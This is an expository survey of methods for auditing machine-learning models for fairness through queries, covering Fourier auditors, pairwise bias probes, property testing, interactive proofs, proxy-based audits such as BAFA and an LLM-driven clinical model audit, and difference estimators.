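In their paper on model updates, Ajarra and Basu object that manipulation-proofness is too restrictive, because a company that must preserve as many answers as it takes to learn the model can hardly change the model at all. This is a fair objection to an audit that imitates the model by active learning. It is a weaker objection to Yan and Zhang's stopping rule, which in the income example would let the lender move its cutoff anywhere between $30,000 and $40,000.

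### Measuring only what the property needs

Ajarra and colleagues designed their Active Fourier Auditor for cases where the auditor doesn't know the model class. The method describes a model by its Fourier coefficients, one for each set of yes/no facts about an applicant. It codes each fact and the model's answer as +1 or −1. A set's coefficient is the average of the model's answer times the product of the facts in the set. It measures how closely the answer follows that product.

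For the empty set, the coefficient is the average answer. For a single fact, it measures how strongly the answer goes with that fact, and for a pair, it measures how much the answer depends on the combination. In real data the facts are correlated, so the method first adjusts the products to remove the overlap between them.

The parity gap needs only one of these coefficients, the one for group membership, provided that this fact comes first in the adjustment. If α is the minority's share of the population, a short calculation gives

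coefficient = 2·√(α(1 − α))·gap.

For the lender, that is 2 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.06.

Robustness depends on all the coefficients. Suppose noise randomly flips some of an applicant's facts, leaving a correlation of ρ between the old and new value of each. For independent facts, the average product of the model's answers before and after the noise is the sum of ρ^|S| times the squared coefficient over all sets S, where |S| is the number of facts in the set. Large sets count for less because noise is more likely to disturb them. The share of answers that flip is half of one minus this sum. (Ajarra and colleagues equate the sum itself with the flip rate. That must be a slip, because the sum is 1 for a model that gives everyone the same answer.)

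Twenty facts can be combined into more than a million sets, too many to measure one by one. The auditor starts with all the sets in one batch and splits it into those that contain the first fact and those that don't. The auditor then uses queries to estimate each half's weight, which is the sum of its squared coefficients. Any half whose weight is below a threshold τ is discarded, and the others are split by the next fact, until each remaining batch contains a single set. Because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, at most 1/τ batches can remain after the discards at any stage.

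Ajarra and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of 1/ε queries for robustness and for individual fairness, which asks whether similar people get the same answer. The parity gap takes on the order of 1/ε², the same as random sampling, which makes sense because the gap is a single average, rescaled.

In the experiments, the Fourier method had a lower error than random sampling on all nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of model. With a logistic regression trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, its average error in the parity gap was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for random sampling and 0.312 for the best variant of Yan and Zhang's approach. With a logistic regression trained on data about drug use, the errors were too large for either the Fourier method (0.220) or random sampling (0.254) to be useful.

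These results are questionable. The errors reported for neural networks and random forests are identical to three decimal places on COMPAS and on a dataset of school students. In the robustness tests, random sampling with 1,000 samples was off by as much as 0.333. A rate measured on even 500 random pairs of inputs has a standard error of at most 0.022, so chance cannot explain an error that large. The baseline probably measured a different quantity from the reference value, or used a different population. The experiments therefore don't establish that the method beats properly conducted random sampling.

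### Comparing applicants in pairs

Ajarra and Basu's method, published in September 2026, also uses a version space, but its candidates are bias probes, functions that predict the difference between the lender's answers to any pair of applicants, one from each group. The auditor submits a pair, and the lender returns only this difference, which is 1 if only the minority applicant gets a yes, −1 if only the majority applicant does, and 0 if both get the same answer. The average difference over random pairs equals the parity gap, however the auditor matches the applicants. The auditor keeps every probe that fits the answers so far and submits only pairs on which those probes disagree.

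This removes the penalty for a small minority, because every pair contains one applicant from each group. A probe that is wrong on 1% of pairs misstates the gap by at most two percentage points, whether the minority makes up half of the applicants or a hundredth. Ajarra and Basu also claim that, for linear models, probes avoid the worst case that defeats active learning. That seems too strong. If the lender refuses a single minority applicant on the circle, a comparison can reveal this only when the pair includes that person, so the auditor still has to try the applicants one by one.

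They compared their method with random sampling and with a reconstruction baseline, which learns a full model from a finite list of candidates and computes the gap on that model. After 1,000 queries, the probes generally had a much smaller error than either baseline, but reconstruction had almost no error when it found the target on its list. On COMPAS with linear models, the probes had an error of 0.00002 and Yan and Zhang's method had an error of 0.00005, a difference too small to matter.

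Imitation did worse when the lender gave false answers. In one test on COMPAS, an adversary tried to falsify up to 40% of answers. The reconstruction baseline's error rose from zero to 0.074, while the probes' error rose from 0.019 to 0.021. A single false answer can eliminate the true model from the set of models consistent with the answers (the version space). The robust version of the probes replaces each pair with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. If an honest audit needs 100 queries, the theoretical guarantee at this level of falsification requires about 415 repetitions of each, or about 41,500 queries.

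The probes are also meant to keep the auditor from copying the lender's model. They revealed less about it than reconstruction did, but the protection is only partial. A difference of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, and with approval rates of 50% and 60%, half of all random pairs produce such a difference.

### Finding another model with the same gap

In the model-updates paper, Ajarra and Basu ask how many examples an auditor needs to find, in a new model class, a model with the same parity gap as the current one. A lender might want to do this before replacing its linear model with a neural network. Their answer depends on the SP dimension, a version of the VC dimension for statistical parity (also called demographic parity).

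Linear rules with two inputs can produce all eight combinations of yes and no for two women and one man, as long as the three are not in a straight line when plotted. Approving only the first woman gives the same parity gap as approving only the second, whether or not the man is approved. Approving everyone gives the same gap as approving no one. The eight combinations therefore produce only five distinct gaps. The VC dimension is log₂ 8 = 3, and the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

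The number of examples needed scales as the SP dimension divided by ε², up to logarithmic factors. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so the task is in this sense easier than learning. But Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that the sample sizes are the same up to constant factors.

Random sampling needs about 1/ε² queries for any class. This result requires more because the auditor must name a matching model without knowing the population. If the auditor knows the population, as Yan and Zhang assume, it can estimate the lender's gap by random sampling and then compute every candidate's gap without further queries.

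The experiments fit this explanation. With 1,000 examples from COMPAS, the error in the gap was 0.023, about what random sampling alone would produce. The error was the same whether the new class consisted of neural networks or random forests.

### Testing whether the target belongs to the class

A version space is misleading if it doesn't contain the target. Checking for this is a problem in property testing, a field that grew out of a 1998 paper by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*. A tester must accept any function in a given class and reject any function that disagrees with every member of the class on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It may accept or reject any other function.

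Goldreich and colleagues showed that anyone who can learn a class can also test whether a target belongs to it. The auditor learns a proxy from the class, aiming for a disagreement rate with the target of at most ε/2, and then compares the two on fresh inputs. If the target belongs to the class, the proxy will probably be close to it. A target that is far from every member of the class is also far from the proxy, however well the learning went. In the version of the result stated in *On active and passive testing* (2013), the check needs only on the order of 1/ε queries beyond those used for learning.

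For a million candidate rules and ε = 0.05, the PAC formula gives 673 queries to learn a proxy with 2.5% disagreement. About 600 fresh inputs are then enough to tell 2.5% disagreement from 5%, with a 5% chance of error either way.

The proxy has to belong to the class being tested. If an auditor suspects that the lender uses a linear rule, a neural network that imitates the lender's rule well doesn't show whether the suspicion is correct. *Testing and Learning Convex Sets in the Ternary Hypercube* (2023) solves this by replacing the learned proxy with the closest member of the class. This takes no queries if the auditor knows the population, though it may take a lot of computing. If the target is in the class, the replacement is no further from the first proxy than the target is, so it disagrees with the target at most twice as often as the first proxy does. The auditor therefore has to learn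 the first proxy to within ε/4.

Testing whether a model has a property sometimes takes far fewer queries than learning the model. The standard example is linear classifiers, which theorists call halfspaces. According to *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018), learning a halfspace with n inputs to within error ε takes on the order of n/ε random examples or queries. When the inputs follow a normal distribution, the number of queries a tester needs depends only on ε. The tester can therefore check whether a rule with a million inputs is linear using no more queries than for a rule with ten, and without learning any of the weights.

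As with active learning, the saving depends on the population. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) notes that for an unknown, arbitrary population, testing takes about n samples and queries, so the advantage over learning largely disappears. It also discusses a stricter standard, which measures error relative to how often the function outputs yes. An auditor would want this standard for rare behaviour, but it requires the number of queries to grow at least roughly with log n, even in the easy case.

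Knowing that a model is linear isn't enough to determine its parity gap. In principle, a tester could also find the gap by dividing the class into models with gaps between zero and one point, between one and two, and so on, and testing which set contains the target. Yan and Zhang suggested this approach in 2022 but knew of no testers for such sets.

### Checking a claim with the owner's help

The owner of a model can carry out much of an audit, as long as the auditor can catch a false claim. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies an untrusted party who presents a model and claims it is nearly as accurate as the best one in its class.

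If the class is known to contain a perfect model, the auditor only has to test the proposed model on about 1/ε² random examples and count the mistakes. This number doesn't depend on the class, whereas the number needed for learning grows with the VC dimension. For the same reason, an auditor can check how well a ready-made proxy matches the target with far fewer examples than it would need to train one.

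Without a perfect model, the auditor has to know how good the best model is. An error of 15% might be close to the best the class can achieve or far from it. The other party can supply evidence about this. Suppose a lender claims that no income cutoff predicts repayment with an error below 10%. As evidence, it points to a group of low earners who repaid and a group of higher earners who defaulted, each making up 10% of borrowers. A cutoff low enough to approve any of the first group also approves all of the second, so every cutoff gets at least one of the groups entirely wrong. The auditor only has to confirm the two percentages, which takes a fixed number of random examples.

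Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules made up of d separate cutoffs. Checking a claim about these rules takes on the order of √d examples, while learning them takes on the order of d. They also constructed a class for which checking takes about as many examples as learning, even with the owner's help.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives a method that reduces the number of evaluations an auditor needs to check any claimed rate for a fixed model. An evaluation means running the model on one input and scoring the result, possibly with a human judge. Suppose the owner claims that 3% of a chatbot's replies are toxic. The auditor sets two distances from the claimed rate. An honest owner should pass if the true rate is within the smaller distance, and a dishonest owner should fail if it is beyond the larger. If the two distances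 differ by g, the owner makes on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only on the order of 1/g.

In the simplest version, the auditor picks the inputs, the owner returns a score for each, and the auditor rechecks a random selection of them. With g = 0.01, the owner evaluates about 10,000 replies. It has to falsify at least 1% of the scores to shift the average by one percentage point. If the auditor rechecks 300 of them, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce the number of evaluations the auditor does below the order of 1/g.

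The saving applies only to evaluations. The auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² fresh, real inputs from the population, and no exchange with the owner can reduce that number. The number falls to the order of 1/g if both sides use a public generator of synthetic inputs, seeded with, for example, a lottery result drawn after the owner has fixed the model. The owner can then do its evaluations once and any number of auditors can check them, but the certificate covers only the synthetic population.

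A claim about the parity gap depends on four rates, two for each group. These are the share of applicants who belong to the group and the share who both belong to it and are approved. Small groups again require more evaluations. If the minority is 10% of applicants, certifying its approval rate to within two points requires g to be about 0.002. Ignoring constants, the auditor then needs 500 evaluations and the owner needs 250,000. If the auditor can draw minority applicants directly, the auditor needs 50 and the owner needs 2,500.

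With language models, the owner and the auditor may honestly disagree about whether a reply is toxic. If their scores differ on 1% of replies, the protocol works only if g is larger than two percentage points. At g = 0.05, this disagreement raises the number of evaluations from about 400 to 1,100 for the owner and from 20 to 56 for the auditor, again ignoring constant factors.

The spot checks also require the auditor to get genuine answers from the model. A lender that controls all access to its model could give the same false answer when the auditor repeats a query as it gave in its own evaluation. Couteau and colleagues assume the model stays fixed throughout, so their guarantee doesn't cover an owner who changes it after learning which inputs the auditor will use.

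## Building a proxy from the target's answers

An auditor who imitates the target has to choose what kind of model to use as the proxy, which inputs to send to the target, and when to stop. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats the first two as the basic problems in copying a model through its answers.

Two experiments from 2026 made these choices in very different ways. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) audited text classifiers with Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), which trains small language models on the classifiers' answers. Liu and Yang left most of the choices in their stroke audit to GPT-6 Astra.

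### The two experiments

BAFA measures whether a classifier ranks inputs equally well for two groups. For a classifier that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, the ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about white people and 0.76 for comments about Black people, the gap is 0.14. To compute the gap, the auditor needs comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless.

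Yan and Zhang tracked the range of gaps among all the models that fit the answers. BAFA approximates that range with two proxies, both based on BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters. One is trained towards the largest possible gap and the other towards the smallest, but each must reproduce every score received from the target so far to within 0.01. Both then score 1,000 comments that the auditor hasn't sent yet. The auditor sends the target the 16 on which they differ most, with an adjustment to keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the whole pool, and retrains both proxies. The estimate is the midpoint between their gaps.

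Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two targets, with a pool of about 50,000 texts for each. The first was a model they built themselves, which scored reader comments from the CivilComments dataset. They corrupted the model's training labels to produce a gap of about 0.14. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, which read short biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset and scored how likely each person was to be a professor. Its gap between men and women was smaller, between 0.02 and 0.045.

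Liu and Yang used data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train four models for each of two outcomes: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a sum of fitted curves), gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) and a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models. One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk with no clinical basis.

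GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. The researchers didn't tell it which models were flawed or that anyone had planted flaws, but the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. In each audit, it had to write a formula that imitated the model and a list of the model's problems. Programs checked both against rules that the researchers had fixed before the first run.

### The family of proxy models

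A proxy from the target's own model family is usually easier to fit. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) found this for decision trees and for random forests, which combine many trees. Liu and Yang's results are consistent with this finding. Their proxies were formulas that could contain straight lines, hinges (flat up to some value, then sloping) and products of two inputs. The formulas for logistic regression, which is close to that form, reached an average R² of 0.995. The average was 0.990 for the boosting machines and 0.977 for the boosted trees. Both were higher than the average for the neural networks, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree-based models to be the hardest to fit.

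The size of the target mattered less. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study on simulated patients, had GPT-6 Astra imitate neural networks with 3,457 and 38,401 weights. Using queries alone, Astra reached an R² between 0.92 and 0.98, about the same as when it could see the weights, and did no worse on the larger networks. All the networks had only 20 inputs and computed fairly smooth functions, which probably made the task easier. A language model that reads free text is much harder to imitate.

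An auditor can't train a proxy of the same size and design as GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the choice of small model mattered by replacing BERT with the smaller DistilBERT and the slightly larger RoBERTa. All three reached an error of 0.02 within roughly 200 to 350 queries, but each had only three runs, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

The family of formulas also limits which flaws a proxy can contain. Three of the eight subgroups that Liu and Yang planted can't be expressed exactly in these formulas. Two of them combine three conditions, and the third combines a minimum age of 80 with a type of stroke. GPT-6 Astra still reported all eight subgroups in every run, because it listed problems separately from the formula and could query the target about them. Someone who received only the formula could have missed the three subgroups it can't express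 exactly.

### The first queries

BAFA starts with four texts, one for each combination of group and label. This is the minimum, because computing each group's AUC requires a positive and a negative example. With only one of each, a group's measured AUC must be 0 or 1 unless the two scores are equal.

On Bias-in-Bios, BAFA's average error after 100 queries was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group in proportion to its size. By 250 queries, BAFA's error had fallen to 0.022, while that of stratified sampling was 0.043. An auditor limited to 100 queries may therefore do better with stratified sampling.

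The lender's auditor can estimate the parity gap without labels, but needs enough minority applicants. A random sample of 100 applicants would include only about ten from the minority. Starting with 50 from each group gives a steadier first estimate, and the auditor can still compute the gap correctly because the gap compares rates calculated separately within each group.

GPT-6 Astra received no patient records and made up its own patients. In the earlier study, their ages ranged from 18 to 90, and half of them had each yes/no characteristic. This makes rare combinations of characteristics more common. One target in that study underestimated the risk of women farmers over 65, who were about 4% of the simulated patients. In the invented population, women farmers would be about a quarter of everyone over 65. GPT-6 Astra found this subgroup in all three of its query-only runs.

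The stroke audit provides evidence that a proxy fitted to invented patients can also work on real ones, at least for those models, because Liu and Yang computed R² on real patients.

The reported median of 12 tool calls per run can't be compared directly with BAFA's hundreds of queries, because a single call could request predictions for a whole table of patients, limited mainly by 60 seconds of computing time. An auditor who pays per prediction therefore can't conclude from the 12 calls that such an audit would be cheap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of models, recommends stating whether a query count refers to requests or to individual model evaluations.

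### Choosing later queries

Suppose one of BAFA's proxies gives a comment a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. Whatever the target answers, at least one proxy is off by 0.35 or more and has to change. If both give 0.9, the target's answer will probably change the proxies little. This rule doesn't look for errors the two proxies share, so if both misjudge an unusual kind of comment in the same way, the auditor may never send one to the target.

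The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below the tolerance. The method in the middle column takes its estimate from BAFA's two proxies but chooses its queries by stratified sampling.

| Dataset and tolerance ε | Stratified sampling | Two proxies, stratified queries | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| CivilComments, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
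| Bias-in-Bios, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Bias-in-Bios, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At the tighter tolerance, BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and five times fewer on Bias-in-Bios. Most of the saving on CivilComments came from the two-proxy estimate, which reduced the number of queries by a factor of 13. Choosing the queries by disagreement reduced it by a further factor of three. The total saving is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

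The gains were smaller at a tolerance of 0.05. The last row means very little because the true gap on Bias-in-Bios was at most 0.045, so an auditor who reported a gap of zero without sending any queries would have been within the tolerance.

Each BAFA audit also needs four to six hours on a GPU. On CivilComments, it saves about 5,800 queries in return. That is worthwhile if the provider caps queries or charges a lot for each one, but not if a query costs a fraction of a cent.

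### Choosing queries and reporting a value

Hartmann and colleagues also trained a single BERT proxy the ordinary way, to copy the target's scores. The proxy's scores matched the target's well after a few hundred queries, but its estimate of the AUC gap between groups became reliable only after roughly 500 to 750. Before that, it often got the direction of the gap right but the size badly wrong. Each group's AUC depends on how the scores rank positive examples against negative ones, so a proxy can be close on most scores and still rank many pairs in the wrong order.

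BAFA had reached its target error well before that stage. Choosing queries requires less accuracy than reporting the gap, because the proxies only have to rank useful candidates near the top. An error in the proxy's gap becomes an error in a plug-in estimate, while a ranking mistake wastes a query.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) separated the two uses more clearly in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. They wanted to estimate a large language model's average error on a test set from a small number of examples. In most of their tests, labelling the examples was the costly part. In one variant, which is closer to an audit, the labels already existed and running the target was the costly part.

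The proxy for this variant was a model with 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the target's size. Its prompt included a few worked examples, and it received no further training. The method selects inputs more often if the proxy does badly on them, then gives them less weight in the average to correct for this. An input with three times the usual chance of selection counts for about a third as much. A poor proxy makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average as long as every input has some chance of selection.

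This beat random selection on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. In the main tests, where labels were the main expense, it reduced the estimation error by a median of 32%. Berrada and colleagues also tried estimating the target's error from the proxy's predicted labels. That usually did much worse, although it did well in one test on hate speech. If the proxy is fixed, collecting more real labels never improves such an estimate.

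BAFA can't use the same correction, because it always selects the 16 highest-ranked candidates and the rest have no chance of selection in that round. The gap measured on the texts it has queried could therefore be biased, even though BAFA keeps the mix of groups and labels roughly right, so it has to estimate the gap from the proxies.

Both methods also depend on correct labels. On a dataset of film reviews, Berrada and colleagues found that a larger proxy, with 70 billion parameters, did badly at evaluating a target of the same size. Of the 45 examples on which that target had the highest loss, 75% had wrong labels. A method that selects surprising examples will tend to select mislabelled ones too.

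### Whether BAFA's range is a guarantee

BAFA's range would be certain to contain the true gap if the target belonged to the class of BERT proxies and training found the most extreme members of that class that fit the target's answers. An auditor can't count on either condition. Training improves a network in small steps and may stop before it reaches the extreme, which would make the range too narrow. Training also uses a smooth approximation of the AUC, because the AUC changes in jumps.

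The range depended heavily on the number of training passes per round. Hartmann and colleagues varied this number for a version of BAFA that also tries to keep its queries diverse. At the end of the audit, the range's average width was 0.058 with six passes, 0.009 with eight and 0.139 with ten. The true extremes wouldn't depend on the number of passes.

Finding the true extremes might not help much anyway, because a network with 110 million parameters can match 144 scores and still behave in almost any way on the other comments in the pool. The full range of possible gaps would probably stay very wide. BAFA's range is presumably narrower because trained networks tend to give similar scores to similar texts. It is often reasonable to assume that the target does this too, but its answers don't prove it.

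On CivilComments, the range contained the true gap in 95.4% of rounds. On Bias-in-Bios, where the target was GPT-4.1-mini, it did so in only 33.3%. Averaged over all rounds, the true gap lay about 0.01 outside the range. That is less than the tolerance of 0.02, but it's large for a gap that may itself be only 0.02. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the range isn't guaranteed to contain the true gap when the proxy and target have different designs.

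For simpler families, a computer can find the extremes exactly. According to *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025), researchers have enumerated all the rule lists, rule sets and decision trees that are nearly as accurate as the best model in their family. The range of unfairness is then easy to compute, as *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) points out for rule lists. An auditor would instead enumerate the models that agree with the target's answers. The target's unfairness is guaranteed to fall within the resulting range, provided that the target belongs to the family.

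Random sampling requires no such assumption, but the formula Hartmann and colleagues derive for its sample size, (8/ε²)·ln(4/δ), gives about 87,600 for a tolerance of 0.02 and 95% confidence, which is more than the whole pool of 50,000.

### When to stop

In principle, BAFA stops when half the width of its range is no more than the tolerance. In their experiments, Hartmann and colleagues instead let every audit continue and used the true gap, which they knew, to find when the average error fell below the tolerance. A real auditor doesn't know the true gap, so couldn't have known to stop after 144 queries.

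The rule could have kept the audit going much longer. In a test with the training settings used for CivilComments, the range still had an average width of 0.183 at the end. Half of that width is about 0.09, more than four times the tolerance of 0.02. In the same test, 12% of runs never came within 0.02 of the true gap. On Bias-in-Bios, a narrow range in the wrong place could instead end the audit too early.

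An auditor could also plot fidelity against the number of queries, as *SoK* recommends, and stop when the curve flattens. But fidelity alone isn't enough. The scores of BAFA's single proxy matched the target's well before its gap did, so an auditor who wants to report a gap should plot the estimated gap as well. Even a flat curve is only weak evidence, because a proxy can settle on a wrong value.

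An auditor who needs only a verdict can do without a trained proxy. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, update a test after every answer. They find the pair of approval rates that best explains the answers if the gap is above the legal limit, and the pair that best explains them if it isn't. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

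Λ = ln (best likelihood with a gap above the limit / best likelihood with a gap within the limit).

The auditor stops and reports a violation when Λ rises above an upper threshold, or compliance when it falls below a lower one. If the query budget runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the limit is five points and the auditor has queried 200 applicants from each group. If the observed approval rates are 40% and 60%, the rates within the limit that fit the answers best are 47.5% and 52.5%. The answers are about 95 times as likely under the observed rates as under these, so Λ is about 4.6. If the observed rates are 47% and 53%, the ratio is only about 1.02, and the auditor has learned almost nothing about which side of the limit the lender is on.

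Pitsiorlas and colleagues found the same pattern: audits of models close to the limit often used up the budget without reaching a verdict. Auditing equal opportunity, which compares smaller groups, took more queries than auditing the parity gap. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes saved many queries, but it helped little near the limit. Using scores also changes what the audit measures, since two groups can have the same average score and different approval rates. The thresholds are also practical settings, with no exact error guarantee.

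GPT-6 Astra had no numerical stopping rule. It stopped when it judged that it had seen enough, which took between 7 and 21 tool calls.

### What a faithful proxy can miss

A proxy can have a high R², or high overall fidelity, and still be seriously wrong about a small group. The mean R² values of 0.976 for GPT-6 Astra's formulas and 0.959 for Liu and Yang's shorter ones don't rule out such errors.

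In the planted subgroups, the model's log-odds were too low by 1.0. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this shift turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. If the shift affects 10% of patients, its variance across all patients is

0.1 × 0.9 × 1.0² = 0.09.

If the proxy is right on average, R² is one minus the ratio of the variance of its error to the variance of the target's log-odds. Suppose the target's log-odds have a variance of 2. A proxy that misses the subgroup completely but copies everything else perfectly has an error variance of 0.09, so its R² is 1 − 0.09/2 = 0.955. That still meets the 0.95 standard that Liu and Yang set in advance. If the subgroup made up 5% of patients, R² would be 0.976, the same as GPT-6 Astra's average.

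The researchers' shorter formulas illustrate the problem. They had no term for any of the planted subgroups and still averaged 0.959.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. It missed the weakest of the reversed risk factors, a visual and spatial disorder in one of the logistic regressions. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the flaw first.

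Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, but they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave the script a list of established risk factors. In the earlier study, a script that searched through combinations of characteristics found the women farmers in under a second but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. GPT-6 Astra placed it correctly. An auditor who knows what kind of flaw to expect may not need a language model, but neither experiment tested flaws of a kind that nobody had named or anticipated.

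GPT-6 Astra also reported many things that weren't planted. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 655 (60%) failed a check the researchers had fixed in advance. They had expected no more than 10% to fail. The check was based on the model's average behaviour and, for subgroups and jumps, required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds.

For 412 of the failures, the model did what the report described, but the effect was below 0.25. Nearly all of these were small jumps in tree-based models, which make all their predictions in steps. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something that the researchers couldn't find in the model. They devised these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for the small effects, so the 412 cases show that the reports were mostly accurate but not that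 the problems mattered.

The clean models are a harder test of whether a reader could trust such a list. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them, and in 11 of those 21 the researchers couldn't find the first problem listed. An auditor can check each reported problem by sending the target a few more queries. The check needs no patient outcomes, and a program can do it before anyone reads the list.

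## Measuring the proxy's error and correcting for it

An auditor who has just built a proxy has to measure its disagreement rate on new inputs, drawn at random from the audit's population.

### What a run of agreements proves

If the true disagreement rate is d, the chance that n random queries show no disagreement is (1 − d)^n. The auditor can rule out any d that makes this chance less than 5%. The 95% upper limit on d is therefore the solution of (1 − d)^n = 0.05, which is

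d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for groups of more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who report complication rates of zero.

The lender's auditor needed a disagreement rate of at most 0.2% to guarantee the parity gap to within two points. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes 3/0.002 = 1,500 fresh queries without a single disagreement. Few proxies will pass, since even one with a true rate of 0.1%, half of what the auditor allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 queries without a disagreement. If the auditor decides beforehand to tolerate one disagreement, the test needs about 2,400 queries. An auditor who instead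 keeps adding queries until the upper limit on the disagreement rate is low enough no longer has 95% confidence.

Counting disagreements separately for each group takes fewer queries. Of 1,500 random applicants, only about 150 belong to the minority, so if the sample contains no disagreements, the auditor can conclude only that the minority's disagreement rate is at most 2%. With 300 applicants from each group and no disagreements, the upper limit is 1% for each group. The two limits add up to the same two percentage points, with 600 queries instead of 1,500. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, though, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence in both together needs about 370 applicants per group.

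### Why the check needs its own queries

The auditor can't check the proxy against the same answers used to build it. A proxy that stores the lender's answers to 1,500 applications and refuses everyone else would agree with the lender on all 1,500, so the 3/n rule would give it a disagreement rate of at most 0.2%. But the lender approves 59% of all applicants, so the proxy would be wrong about roughly 59% of the other applicants.

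When the training queries are random, the PAC formula, (1/ε)·ln(|H|/δ), shows how many more queries an auditor needs to check the proxy on the same queries that trained it. For an error of 0.2%, it gives 8,406 queries for a million candidate rules and 1,498 for a single rule fixed before the queries, which matches the 3/n rule. The auditor needs the other 6,900 or so because they picked the proxy for its agreement with the answers used to check it. An auditor who tries ten proxies on one set of fresh queries and keeps whichever makes no mistakes also needs more than 1,498, about 2,650, because |H| is then 10. An auditor who retrains the proxy after a failed check needs a new set of queries for the next check.

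Actively chosen queries are worse for measuring the proxy's error, because they don't represent the population. Suppose a proxy for the income rule is wrong only about applicants who earn between $34,000 and $36,000, who are 1% of the total. A search for the cutoff might place half of its queries in that range, and the auditor would then measure a disagreement rate of 50%. Actively chosen queries can also make the estimate too low, as when BAFA's queries miss a mistake that its two proxies share.

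### Adding the average difference

The fresh random queries used to test the proxy are also a random sample of the target's decisions, so the auditor could estimate the approval rate by counting approvals. Suppose the auditor sends 1,500 fresh applications and the proxy gets 75 of them wrong, or 5%. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 6%, so the proxy's overall approval rate could be off by six points. Counting the lender's approvals in the same 1,500 answers gives the rate to within 2.5 points, so the auditor gets a better estimate without the proxy.

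The auditor can do better than either by looking at the direction of the mistakes. Say that 45 of the 75 were wrong refusals and 30 were wrong approvals. On average, the lender's answers exceed the proxy's by 15/1,500, or one percentage point. If the proxy approves 58% of all 10,000 applicants, the corrected estimate is 59%. With h\* for the target, h for the proxy, and 1 for yes and 0 for no, this is

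estimate = average of h(x) over a large pool + average of h\*(x) − h(x) over the fresh queries.

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Over repeated random draws, the first average centres on the proxy's true approval rate, and the second centres on the target's rate minus the proxy's. Adding the two cancels the proxy's rate and leaves the target's. This holds for any proxy, however bad, that the auditor fixed before drawing the fresh queries. If the proxy refuses everyone, the first average is zero and the second is the share of fresh queries that the lender approved.

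The quality of the proxy affects only the number of queries. With N inputs in the pool and n fresh queries, the variance of the estimate is

Var(h)/N + Var(h\* − h)/n.

For yes/no answers, the difference h\* − h is 0 when the models agree and +1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is d minus the square of the average difference. At a disagreement rate of 5%, that is about 0.05. The target's own answers have a variance of 0.25 at an approval rate of 50%, so the auditor needs about a fifth as many queries as counting would require. With the same number of queries, the margin of error in the example falls from 2.5 points to 1.1. This requires a large pool. With only ten times as many pool inputs as fresh queries, the reduction in queries is 3.3-fold.

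To estimate the parity gap, the auditor corrects each group's approval rate separately and subtracts one from the other. Without a proxy, the auditor had to query all 1,000 minority applicants and about 1,800 majority applicants to get within two points. With a proxy that disagrees with the lender on 5% of each group, the auditor needs about 625 from each group, or 1,250 in all, plus the queries used to build the proxy. The reduction is less than fivefold because querying every minority applicant already leaves no sampling error in that group's rate.

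This estimator's recent popularity began with *Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). They had scientific data in mind, such as thousands of protein structures predicted by a machine-learning model and a few measured in a laboratory. They acknowledged the older survey method and extended it from averages to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, with confidence intervals that need no assumptions about how the model works.

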